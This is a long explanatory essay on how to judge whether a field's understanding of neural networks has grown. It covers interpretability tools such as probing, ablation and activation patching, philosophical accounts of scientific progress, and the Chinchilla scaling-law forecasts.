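# How to Tell Whether a Field's Understanding of Neural Networks Has Grown

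## The question and the vocabulary it needs

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Neural networks now write text and software, recognise images and prove theorems. Engineers write the code that produces a network, but nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, and researchers have been trying to work out those rules for more than a decade. It is hard to tell whether they understand more than they used to. They have published more papers and built better tools, but they could have done so without understanding networks any better. Some scholars think the question itself is mistaken, because people understood these machines from the start.

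### From arithmetic to a trained network

The basic part of a network is the neuron, or unit. A neuron with two inputs computes

h = max(0, w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b)

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative total with zero (the max step). The result, h, is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. As Antikythera's *Learning* explains, stacking weighted sums only produces another weighted sum, so without the max step a deep network could do nothing that a single layer could not.

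Weights and biases together are the network's parameters. Large language models have billions or even trillions of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, and researchers have no idea how to choose good values in advance. They start from random values and let an algorithm correct them. The usual correction rule is gradient descent:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η·∇L(θ(old))

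Here θ stands for all the parameters, L is the loss (a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are), ∇L lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter rises, and η sets the size of the step. Take a neuron with weights 0.8 and 0.8 and bias −1. When both inputs are 1, it outputs 0.6, but suppose it should output 1. With squared error as the loss, the slope for each of the three parameters is 2 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.8, so a step size of 0.1 raises each of them by 0.08. The weights become 0.88 and the bias becomes −0.92, values that nobody chose, and the output moves to 0.84. A language model makes trillions of attempts to predict the next word, with a correction after each.

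Once a network is trained, researchers can print every parameter and record every activation on any input they like. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out how odd this position is. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students learn to understand those lines in a course. Yet nobody could explain, beyond gesturing at the weights, how the trained network decides that a picture shows a cat and not a dog. A full record of the arithmetic explains that decision only in the sense that a list of every molecular collision explains why a kettle boiled.

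### Is the mechanism already known?

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, reject this way of talking. Mysterianism is the view that humans cannot understand the human mind, and they call its extension to machines that people designed "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". They argue that people know a network's structure because they built it, and also know what it is for and which mathematical function it is trained to approximate. A single unit does roughly what logistic regression does, a standard statistical formula that nobody finds mysterious, and they see no reason why thousands of such units should be harder to understand in principle than one. Unpredictability doesn't prove ignorance either, because experts understand pendulums and databases even when they cannot predict their behaviour. On this view, only the data that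 the network has stored remains unknown. They suspect that "understanding" has no technical meaning in claims that networks are not understood, and that the mystery helps to sell the product.

Statements of the kind they object to are easy to find. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a company that sells AI systems, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

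But someone can know a network's arithmetic without knowing its algorithm. The neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information: what task it performs, what procedure it uses, and what physical or mathematical material carries out that procedure. Everything on the list of known things answers the first or third question. Suppose engineers train a network to add two numbers between 0 and 99. It may store all 10,000 sums, or it may add digit by digit and carry. Either way it has the same architecture, purpose and kind of units, so the engineers can't tell from the list which procedure it learned. Knowing the training data may not help either, because the same data can produce both. If training left some sums out, a network that stores sums fails on them and one that adds digit by digit does not.

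That seems to me-free ground on which the critics lose the main point but keep a smaller one.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should read: "The critics lose the main point here but keep a smaller one."]

"Understanding" has no fixed meaning in this debate, although philosophers have proposed several, and the slogans on both sides claim too much. Amodei himself concedes in a footnote that people often understand a system, such as an economy or a snowflake, in principle but not in detail. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, grant the critics' point that nothing about the learning process is hidden. They see complexity as the obstacle, because a network has a very large number of interacting parts and learns from data that nobody can characterise simply.

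### Two research communities

Interpretability researchers mostly start from a trained network and try to explain what it does and why. In mechanistic work, they study the network's internal computation. They look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, and circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out one task. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likens this work to natural science because researchers observe, conjecture and refute, although the object they study is a formal system. The essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of understanding networks fully, while some researchers have turned to more pragmatic aims.

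The second community studies the science of deep learning, the theory of how networks learn and how training unfolds. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate the contrast with two questions. "Why did the model do X on this input?" concerns one set of weights, while "why did the model develop this behaviour?" concerns a process that produces many networks. They complain that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single moment, so a circuit found in one network may be missing from a larger model in the same family or from a copy trained from a different random initialization. Simon and colleagues want a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory that predicts coarse quantities such as the loss. They compare it to physics and interpretability to biology, and they admit that a theory at this level cannot on its own explain what a network's internal parts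 mean.

### One neuron, three tools

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, invent a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A simplified version needs one neuron:

h = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

Let x1 be 1 when the previous word is "Nobel" and 0 otherwise, and let x2 be 1 when the current word is "Peace" and 0 otherwise. Both are activations of earlier neurons. The neuron computes AND, so h is active only when both words are present, and it then raises the network's score for "Prize". The last two columns of the table show what happens to h when a researcher overwrites x1.

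| x1 | x2 | h | h with x1 set to 0 | h with x1 set to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. If the four inputs are equally common, a probe that sees only h can guess whether the previous word was "Nobel" with 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for blind guessing. So h carries information about x1, though h is not a "Nobel" detector. A probe on the earlier layer is more misleading. The rule "x1 + x2 is greater than 1.5" picks out "Nobel Peace" perfectly, but the probe is combining x1 and x2 itself, before the network has done so. A probe can show that information is available at some point in the network, but not whether the network uses it.

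Ablation tests whether a network uses a part by removing that part and watching the output. Setting x1 to zero changes h in only one row of the table, where both words are present. A researcher who tried it only on "Nobel" without "Peace" would see no effect and might conclude that x1 does not matter. Another common method replaces an activation with its average, here 0.5. This changes two rows and gives h the value 0.5, which it never has on a real input. Heimersheim and Nanda consider averages slightly more principled than zeros, because zero has no special meaning in most networks. In this toy network, however, zero does have a meaning and the average is the artificial value. With either method, the researcher has to ask whether the output changed because information was lost or because the replacement was a value that never occurred in training.

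Activation patching avoids some of this by copying activations from a run on one input into a run on another. To find where a language model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", researchers run it on "The Louvre is in", save some activations, paste them into the Colosseum run and see whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. The two prompts have the same grammar and language, so the patch isolates the landmark. If the source were an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, the patch would isolate the language instead.

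For the toy neuron, let (1, 1) be the clean input and (0, 0) the corrupted one. Noising copies a corrupted value into the clean run. Copying the corrupted x1 gives (0, 1), and h falls from 1 to 0. The same happens with x2, so each input is necessary. Denoising does the opposite and copies a clean value into the corrupted run. Restoring x1 or x2 alone leaves h at 0, and only restoring both, or h itself, brings back the clean answer. Someone who only denoised one input at a time would therefore report that neither input matters. For a neuron that computes OR, denoising one input at a time identifies both inputs, while noising identifies neither.

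The choice of corrupted input matters as much as the direction. If the corrupted input is (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), restoring x1 alone is enough to recover the output, and x2 does not show up in the results because it has the same value in both runs. Automating the search does not fix this. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) finds that a search that denoises the inputs of an AND gate one after another keeps only one of the two, and the order determines which one it loses.

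Even the label "AND" goes beyond the formula. Activations in real networks are not confined to 0 and 1, and if x1 could reach 2, the neuron would output 1 even without "Peace". A neuron with different parameters, h = max(0, 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 3), gives the same answers in all four rows. So the explanation "it computes AND" holds only over a certain range of inputs and covers more than one set of parameters. This makes it useful, but also means a researcher can get it wrong. A reader can check it here against four rows, but with 100 such inputs the table would have about 10^30 rows.

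### One person's understanding and a field's

A doctoral student might work out a formula for the "Nobel Peace" neuron, write it in a notebook and leave for another job. Her field still wouldn't understand the neuron, even though she did. For the field to understand it, other people must be able to find her explanation, check it and use it on networks she never saw.

The opposite also happens, when a result is on record but hardly anyone understands it. In November 2026, mathematicians gained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, and a machine had proposed the decisive step. The theorem is settled, but the person who released the proof says he does not fully understand it. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) calls this gap an "understanding debt": until somebody understands why the method works, nobody can apply it to the next problem.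 Three days after the proof was certified, three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration whose goals included a human-readable version.

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston argued that mathematicians make progress by advancing human understanding, and that they are not trying to fill an "abstract production quota" of theorems. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) similarly argues that proofs no human can follow contribute nothing to the activity mathematicians are engaged in.

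Counting papers or tools in interpretability is open to the same objection and a worse one. A theorem with a correct proof is at least true, but an interpretability finding may not describe anything a network has learned. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that several standard methods can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Counting features is also unreliable. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million in one medium-sized model using sparse autoencoders, which are second models that rewrite a network's activations as a few active items from a long learned list. He also believes that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. The first number depends on how long a list the researchers chose to train, and the second is a guess. Biderman and colleagues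 add that sparse autoencoders with different random starts can learn different features from the same network.

Without an agreed unit for measuring understanding, estimates vary widely. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the understood share of top models' workings below 0.01%, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

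Biderman and colleagues accept that nobody can measure a theory like a benchmark score, and propose looking at what it enables people to do. Four candidate signs of growth come from their proposal and the wider literature. Prediction means that researchers can say in advance what a network will do or how its training will turn out. Intervention means that they can change a chosen part of a network or its training and get the effect they expected. Compression means that they can replace a long description of a network with a much shorter one that still accounts for its behaviour. Engineering use means that people who build networks do it better because of what the field has learned.

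## What philosophers say growing understanding consists in

We can look for prediction, intervention, compression and engineering use in a field, but whether any of them amounts to growth depends on what growth in a science is. Philosophers have argued about that since the 1960s without settling it. In *Understanding scientific progress*, Finnur Dellsén (2021) narrows the question. He asks only about improvements in how scientists represent the world, so a bigger budget doesn't count. He takes one topic at a time, because a field can progress on one phenomenon while regressing on another. He also separates what constitutes progress from what only promotes it. For example, randomised trials promote progress in medicine by helping researchers find out which treatments work, but running a trial is not itself progress in his sense.

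### Four rival accounts

Karl Popper held that a science progresses when its accepted theories come closer to the truth, and Ilkka Niiniluoto has worked out this idea in the most detail. A new theory can be false and still be closer to the truth than an old one, because it covers more or contains fewer errors. Astronomers would have made some progress by giving up Ptolemy's model of the heavens for Tycho Brahe's, in which the Sun still circles the Earth, and more by adopting Kepler's. Closeness to the truth is hard to measure because, on the existing definitions, a theory's score changes with the language used to state it, and no language is obviously the right one.

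Alexander Bird thinks scientific progress is the accumulation of knowledge. Philosophers normally take knowledge to require truth, belief and justification. So on Bird's account, a scientist's correct guess does not count as progress until there is good evidence for it.

Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan hold that a science progresses when its practitioners have fewer or less important unsolved problems. The practitioners' own assumptions determine what counts as a problem and what counts as a solution, and a solution need not be true. Dellsén objects in *The Noetic Approach* that medieval physicians would then have made progress by explaining why bloodletting cures most diseases, even though it doesn't. Of the four accounts, this is the easiest for a field to apply to itself. It is also the easiest to abuse, because researchers can shorten their list of problems by deciding that a hard one never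 mattered.

Dellsén's own account, which he calls noetic after a Greek word for understanding, says that progress is an increase in understanding. In *Understanding the Progress of Science*, McCoy combines this account with the previous idea and treats problem-solving as a way to measure how much scientists understand.

A field could grow on one of these accounts and stand still on another.

| Account | What would count as growth | What would count as none |
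|---|---|---|
| Closer to the truth (Popper, Niiniluoto) | Scientists replace an accepted theory with one that covers more or errs less | They apply an accepted theory to a new case and leave the theory as it was |
| More knowledge (Bird) | They gain good evidence for a truth they did not know before | Someone publishes a correct theory before anyone has enough evidence to know it |
| More problems solved (Kuhn, Laudan) | By their own standards, they have fewer or less pressing open problems | The list of open problems stays as long and as pressing as it was |
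| More understanding (Dellsén) | New public information lets people work out more of what a phenomenon depends on | True but useless facts pile up, or the discoverers keep their result secret |

### Knowing what depends on what

Dellsén has defined understanding twice. In the definition given in *Scientific Progress* (2016), a person partly understands something if she grasps how to correctly explain or predict some aspects of it in the right sort of circumstances. Grasping includes being able to anticipate what would happen if parts of the thing were different. A student who has memorised one correct explanation but is lost when the example changes hasn't grasped it. Prediction alone can be enough for partial understanding. Someone who can forecast storms from many different barometer readings understands a little about the weather, even if she cannot explain it.

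In 2021 he moved from these abilities to what he thinks underlies them. On this account, a person understands a phenomenon if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of its dependence relations, and she understands it better as the model becomes more accurate or more comprehensive. The main dependence relation is causation, but there are others, such as the dependence of water's freezing point on the structure of its molecules.

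Dellsén illustrates this with an object attached to a spring. Pull the object a distance x from its resting position and let go, and its acceleration is

a = −kx/m

where k is the stiffness of the spring and m is the object's mass. The minus sign means that the spring pulls the object back. If k is 20 newtons per metre, x is 0.1 metres and m is 0.5 kilograms, the object starts back at 4 metres per second squared. An object with twice the mass starts at 2. Its volume makes no difference, and knowing this is also part of understanding the system. If the object rests on a rough table, the model needs another term:

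a = −kx/m + μg

Here μ measures the friction between the object and the table, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8. Anyone who understands this model can use it to control the object's motion as well as predict it. To keep the object still, one can set a to zero and solve for μ, which gives kx/(mg), or about 0.41, and then use a sheet of sandpaper with at least that much friction.

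Park (2017), in *Does Scientific Progress Consist in Increasing Knowledge or Understanding?*, noticed that the 2016 definition requires better explanations or better predictions, but not necessarily both. Doctors once blamed disease on an imbalance of four bodily fluids, and later on foul air. By that definition, the change was progress if the foul-air theory predicted more, even though both theories had the cause wrong. Under the 2021 definition it counts as less progress, because someone who blames the air has a poor model of what infection depends on.

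Dellsén also changed his mind about whose understanding counts. At first he meant the scientists' understanding. But if a company's researchers explain a phenomenon and keep the result secret, he does not want to call that scientific progress, partly because doing so would reward secrecy. He now says progress consists in public information, such as journal articles, that enables relevant members of society to understand more. An article can count before anyone has read it. This matches the earlier point about the doctoral student and her notebook, though it is a lenient standard for articles that nobody reads.

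### Cases that separate knowledge from understanding

Dellsén argues that progress follows understanding and not knowledge, which he supports with cases in which a science gains one without the other. His best example of understanding without new knowledge is Einstein's 1905 paper on Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Einstein showed that if heat is the motion of molecules, particles large enough to see under a microscope should jitter visibly. Many physicists still doubted the molecular theory, and Einstein wasn't sure that the jitter he had derived was the one that others had observed. He wrote that he could "form no judgment in the matter". Dellsén concludes that Einstein didn't know that the theory was true or that the phenomenon was real, so he added no knowledge of either, though hardly anyone would deny that he made progress.

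One might reply that Einstein did learn that the theory would explain the motion if both were real. Dellsén answers with an example that Bird had used against Laudan. Nicole Oresme, a fourteenth-century scholar, believed that hot goat's blood splits diamonds. If he had invented a theory of why it does, he too would have learned that his theory would explain the splitting if both were real. Counting that sort of knowledge as progress would therefore mean counting Oresme's as progress too.

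Knowledge can grow without understanding. In 2004 a satirical paper reported that births outside Berlin's hospitals rose along with the number of storks around the city. The correlation was real, and readers who learned of it gained knowledge, but they learned nothing about what either number depends on. Similarly, if untrained observers recorded the date and time of every seagull they saw around New York, but not where they looked or how many observers there were, they would collect thousands of truths that nobody could use to predict or explain anything about seagulls.

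Bird partly accepts the point. He imagines a team that counts and classifies the grains of sand on a beach, and he agrees that they add much to knowledge but little to progress. He says his account covers only whether there is progress, not how fast it goes. In defence, Park distinguishes significant from insignificant knowledge and argues that Dellsén needs the same distinction. A researcher could explain why each of a million people has the exact number of hairs on their head that they do. She would produce a million pieces of understanding, but no journal would publish them. Dellsén replied in *Scientific Progress, Understanding, and Knowledge* (2018) that the hair example is an equal problem for both accounts, while the stork example is a problem only for Bird's. That is fair as a point in the debate, but none of these philosophers supplies a measure of significance, so nobody can establish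 that a field has grown by counting its facts or its correct explanations.

### Does progress need justification?

Park's main objection is that Dellsén's account of understanding requires neither belief nor justification. Park handles the Einstein case by widening Bird's account, so that progress includes gaining a means to knowledge as well as knowledge itself. Einstein's paper then counts as progress because it helped Jean Perrin establish the existence of molecules in 1908. Dellsén thinks the widened account counts far too much as progress. If a funding agency doubled the budget of evolutionary biology on condition that all biologists adopt intelligent design, and the money later led to discoveries, the account would count abandoning natural selection as progress.

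Park (2019), in *Scientific Understanding, Fictional Understanding, and Scientific Progress*, answers that this story contains two events. He counts adopting intelligent design as a step backwards and says the extra money lies outside the scope of a theory of progress. He also cites Ignaz Semmelweis, who tested five false explanations for the deaths in a Vienna maternity ward before finding the true one, and Ian Wilmut's team, which failed about 300 times before cloning a sheep in 1996. Park thinks they were making progress throughout these failures, and that Dellsén must deny this.

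This objection is stronger against Dellsén's 2016 definition than his 2021 one. Semmelweis learned five things that the deaths did not depend on, and the 2021 definition explicitly includes such information. Wilmut's failures are a less clear case, since an attempt can fail without revealing why.

Park also imagines one child explaining to another that Batman could beat Superman because Batman only needs to carry kryptonite. The second child says "I understand", though neither child believes the explanation. Park asks how a scientist's understanding differs from the children's if understanding needs no belief or justification. Dellsén could answer that understanding requires accuracy, and the children cannot be accurate about Batman because he does not exist. But Dellsén cannot offer the scientist a way to tell by introspection which kind of understanding she has.

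Emmerson (2022), in *Understanding and scientific progress*, challenges that point with a case from the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig. Someone learns from a library book why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America. The book is right, but nearly every other book on the subject is wrong. Kvanvig said the reader understands without knowing. Stephen Grimm, another philosopher, replied that it depends on why the book is right. The reader both knows and understands if the book's author was careful, but does neither if the author was sloppy and lucky. Emmerson says the same of Einstein, who seems to have had both knowledge and understanding if we stress his expertise, but neither if we stress how little evidence he had.

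Emmerson prefers the second reading. In 1905 nobody could tell whether Einstein had explained Brownian motion, just as nobody could tell in March 2020 whether an Oxford model was right that up to 68% of people in Britain might already have caught the new coronavirus. Only tests could settle either question, and the tests that would let Dellsén call such work understanding would also provide the justification Bird wants. Emmerson adds that if Einstein had already provided understanding, Perrin's experiments would have had nothing left to contribute.

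The first of these arguments seems to confuse whether Einstein was right with whether anyone could tell. A map drawn from travellers' reports may be accurate before a surveyor checks it. The complaint about Perrin is more serious, but Dellsén's 2021 account allows a reply. On that account, progress consists in information that enables people to understand, and Dellsén grants that without confirmation people could not tell an accurate model from its inaccurate rivals and would rarely use it. So Perrin enabled more understanding by showing which model to use.

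Dellsén has one more argument against requiring justification. Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each proposed a carrier of heredity that does not exist. When Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri proposed chromosomes in 1902–1904, a biologist who remembered those failures had reason to distrust their proposal too, perhaps enough that she could not be said to know it was right. Dellsén finds it absurd that old mistakes should stop a correct theory from being progress. Bird could reply that three failures give little reason for doubt when there is direct evidence from sea urchins and grasshoppers.

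This dispute matters less for judging a whole field than its length suggests, because Bird and Dellsén would both have to look for the same evidence. Bird would say that understanding grows when the evidence arrives, and Dellsén that the evidence reveals growth that has already happened.

### Lakatos and Kuhn on judging theories

Imre Lakatos proposed a test that an outsider can apply to a field's record. In a 1970 essay, he argued that critics should judge a research programme over time rather than by a single theory. Its members keep a core of basic assumptions, and when observations conflict with this core, they adjust the auxiliary assumptions around it. Every programme meets such conflicts, so these adjustments are legitimate. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its adjustments yield new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they only account for failures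 already observed.

When Uranus departed from the orbit predicted by Newton's theory, Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. He calculated where to look, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. In 1859 he again proposed unseen matter, this time near the Sun, to explain why Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit. Astronomers searched for decades for a planet there, which they named Vulcan, but never found it. Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit without it. Anyone who had kept inventing reasons why Vulcan was hard to see would have protected Newton's theory without learning anything.

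By this standard, a field grows when its revised theories lead to unexpected predictions that turn out to be right, and degenerates when each revision only fits the latest failure. Lakatos set no deadline, though, and he accepted that a degenerating programme can recover. The test is therefore more conclusive for a field's past thirty years than for its past three.

In a 1977 essay, Kuhn listed five marks of a good theory. It should be accurate, meaning that its consequences agree with observation. It should be consistent, internally and with other accepted theories. It should have broad scope, extending beyond the cases that prompted it. It should be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected. And it should be fruitful, leading researchers to new phenomena or new relations between known ones.

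A field whose newer theories do better on several of these marks, and worse on none, has grown by Kuhn's standards. If every gain on one mark comes with a loss on another, the list does not settle whether the field has grown, and Kuhn did not think any formula could. Two astronomers could share all five values and still choose differently between Copernicus's astronomy and Ptolemy's. Copernicus's was no more accurate until Kepler reworked it, and it conflicted with the physics of its day. It needed fewer circles to account roughly for the planets' paths, but computing a position took no less labour.

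### Woodward and de Regt on what understanding allows people to do

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argues that to explain an outcome, one must be able to answer "what if things had been different" questions about it, which ask how it would have changed if its causes had been different. Showing that the outcome was to be expected is not enough. He spells this out using interventions. An intervention changes one quantity in such a way that any effect on a second quantity has to come through the first. If the second quantity would change under such an intervention, the first is a cause of it.

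The barometer shows how this standard differs from the one Dellsén proposed in 2016. Its needle falls before a storm, so an observer can use it to predict storms, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. The reading and the storm both depend on air pressure, and someone who knows only the correlation gets the "what if" question wrong. The spring formula passes this "what if" test because changing the mass or the stretch changes the acceleration as calculated. It passes only within limits, since a spring stretched too far stops obeying the formula. For Woodward, an explanation need not hold everywhere, but it is deeper if it holds under a wider range of changes.

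On this view, a field's understanding has grown if its members can answer more of these questions, over a wider range, and those answers prove correct when someone makes the change. Finding another correlation is not enough if they cannot say how changing one variable would affect the other.

Henk de Regt proposes that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. His standard example is a gas in a closed container. Someone who pictures the gas as fast-moving particles can see that heating makes them move faster, that they then strike the walls harder and more often, and that the pressure must rise. She needs an equation only to work out how much it rises. Intelligibility depends on training as well as on the theory, so scientists may easily understand a theory that baffled the generation before them.

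A field's understanding grows in de Regt's sense when its members can foresee roughly what will happen in new cases without computing each one from scratch. Their predictions still have to be checked, because a theory can feel easy and be wrong. De Regt asks whether scientists can use a theory to draw inferences about a system and to predict and control its behaviour. As Emmerson notes, he does not require even the theory's central parts to be true.

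### Can a false assumption carry understanding?

Scientists often explain things with assumptions they know to be false. Under Boyle's law, halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. The standard derivation assumes that the gas molecules never collide with each other, although they collide constantly. Physicists could derive the same law from the true assumption that the collisions balance out, but they still teach the false version.

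Dellsén, following Michael Strevens, thinks it is right to explain Boyle's law by assuming, falsely, that gas molecules do not collide. The assumption adds to understanding by showing vividly that collisions make no difference to the law, even though it takes the theory further from the truth. Astronomers similarly treat planets as points with mass and no size, which makes it clear that the orbits do not depend on the planets' volumes. Ignoring friction in the spring example is different, because friction does affect the acceleration. That falsehood is a temporary convenience, and people understand more once they replace it.

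Park thinks that Bird can accommodate all this, because scientists can believe that an idealised theory is approximately true and gain knowledge when they use it to predict what they will observe. This reply works better for the frictionless table than for the gas. "Molecules never collide" is not approximately true of the air in a room, and it is useful only because its falsity does not matter for this one law.

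So a false idealisation can provide understanding if what it distorts makes no difference to the thing explained. Researchers have to check this separately for each thing they explain. For example, assuming that gas molecules never collide is harmless when explaining pressure, but it would ruin an explanation of how smells spread. Air molecules travel at hundreds of metres per second, but a smell crosses a still room much more slowly because the molecules keep colliding.

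### What a mechanistic explanation has to be

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, applies this kind of philosophy to neural networks. Its authors accept that understanding involves compression, but they want more than a short description. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations with four properties:

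- Model-level: the explanation concerns the network itself, and not a larger system that adds web search, other programs or several networks working together.
- Ontic: it refers to things that are really there in the network, and not just to notions that help a reader to make predictions.
- Causal-mechanistic: it follows the process step by step from cause to effect without gaps. A correlation is not enough, and neither is a statement of what some part is for.
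- Falsifiable: some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

They also separate two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. If the network in the earlier example, which adds numbers below 100, has stored all 10,000 sums, the explanation "it adds digit by digit and carries" gets every output right but every intermediate step wrong. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, a field would have grown if researchers could state the steps and find them inside the network, but not if they produced only explanations that predict its outputs.

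The demand for real entities is hard to reconcile with useful falsehoods, because the authors class explanations that rest on idealisations as a different, non-ontic kind. Yet they ask only for a close match between an explanation and a network, and concede that how close it must be depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to guarantee that a system is safe needs a more exact explanation than someone who wants to nudge its behaviour. Two researchers with different purposes could therefore agree on every measurement but disagree about whether they have explained the network.

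Ayonrinde and Jaburi's project also rests on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms by which networks handle cases they were not trained on. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if this is false. Researchers might then still learn to predict and control networks without finding the step-by-step explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi seek. That would be growth by de Regt's standard and perhaps by Woodward's.

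## Predictions made before the result is known

In 1862 Charles Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar that keeps its nectar at the bottom of a nearly 30-centimetre spur. He reasoned that something had to pollinate it, so the island must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. Biderman and colleagues retell the story because AI research has few like it. Researchers describe the behaviour of trained networks in great detail but rarely predict it before training.

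### Why the timing matters

People who already know the facts can adjust a theory until it fits them. A formula with five adjustable constants can pass through any five measurements, errors included, so its perfect fit is no evidence for it. The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued in 2004 that predictions count for more because they guard against this. A theory tuned too closely to old data tends to fail on new data, so success on new data suggests that the theory wasn't over-tuned. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions mainly impress the uninformed, since a theory and the facts that support it are the same whichever came first. His logic is hard to fault, but a reader usually can't see how many formulas a researcher tried and threw away. That matters much less if the forecast was recorded before the experiment.

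In many studies, researchers set aside some existing results, fit a formula to the rest and test how well it predicts the results they set aside. This catches crude over-tuning, but the researchers can still look at those results, change the method and try again. If they instead publish a forecast before anyone runs the experiment, they get only one attempt, as long as someone also keeps count of the forecasts that fail.

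### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues divide this into three abilities, each harder than the one before. The first is predicting some property of a network from its training set-up, ideally before the run begins. The second is intervening on training, by noticing that a run is heading towards a bad result and redirecting it before it ends. The third is designing training, by choosing the desired properties and constructing a procedure that reliably produces them.

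The field has had some success with each of the less demanding kinds of prediction. One group predicted, from an idea about how training works, that a language model would be more likely to memorise text it met late in training than text it met early. Their first experiments found no effect of order, but later ones with better methods did. The result also held in other models, which is some evidence against the objection that anyone who keeps refining a method will eventually confirm something. Before a large model is trained, nobody can yet list the specific passages it will memorise.

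For the second rung, Bergsma et al. (2026), in *Scaling with Collapse*, use the fact that the loss curves of well-trained models of different sizes fall onto a single curve once rescaled. A run that drifts from that curve has probably developed a fault, and engineers can catch it early. The top rung has few examples. For instance, no known training method makes the share of women among the doctors, pilots and other workers an image generator draws exactly match their share of those jobs in the United States. Putting women in the training pictures at that rate doesn't work.

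Biderman and colleagues call the abilities on this ladder necessary signs of understanding but not sufficient ones. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing what drives it, or find a good training procedure by trying thousands of them. Prediction is still necessary, because a theory that predicts nothing hardly counts as a theory.

### Scaling laws

The field's best forecasts are of loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. The best-known version is

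L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and however much text it had, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model and the third is the penalty for having finite text. Researchers train many small models, record their losses and choose the five constants that fit best.

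Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used scaling laws for language models in 2020. They found that loss fell as a power law as models, data and computing grew. Their fit implied that a developer with ten times the computing should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. They modeled loss as E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, and estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

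This made a forecast possible. DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. For about the same computing it could train a model a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For the smaller model, N^0.34 is about 4,870 and D^0.28 is about 2,520, so

L = 1.69 + 406.4/4,870 + 410.7/2,520 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

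The same sum for Gopher gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. The formula therefore predicts a lower loss for the smaller model. DeepMind trained this model, named it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Kaplan's curves had fit the loss of existing models well but were a poor guide to which model to build next.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recovered Hoffmann's data points from a figure in the paper and refitted the formula. The published constants did not fit the points well, and the published margins of error were so narrow that obtaining them would have required over 600,000 training runs. The original team traced the problem to fitting software that had stopped too early. The new constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366) hardly change the two forecasts, but they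 do change the sizes of the terms that add up to each one.

| Constants | Model | Unavoidable loss | Penalty for size | Penalty for text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann | Gopher | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Besiroglu | Chinchilla | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Besiroglu | Gopher | 1.82 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |

Limited text adds twice as much to Chinchilla's loss as limited model size does under the first set of constants, but slightly less than model size does under the second. Someone who checked only the total loss could easily miss this difference.

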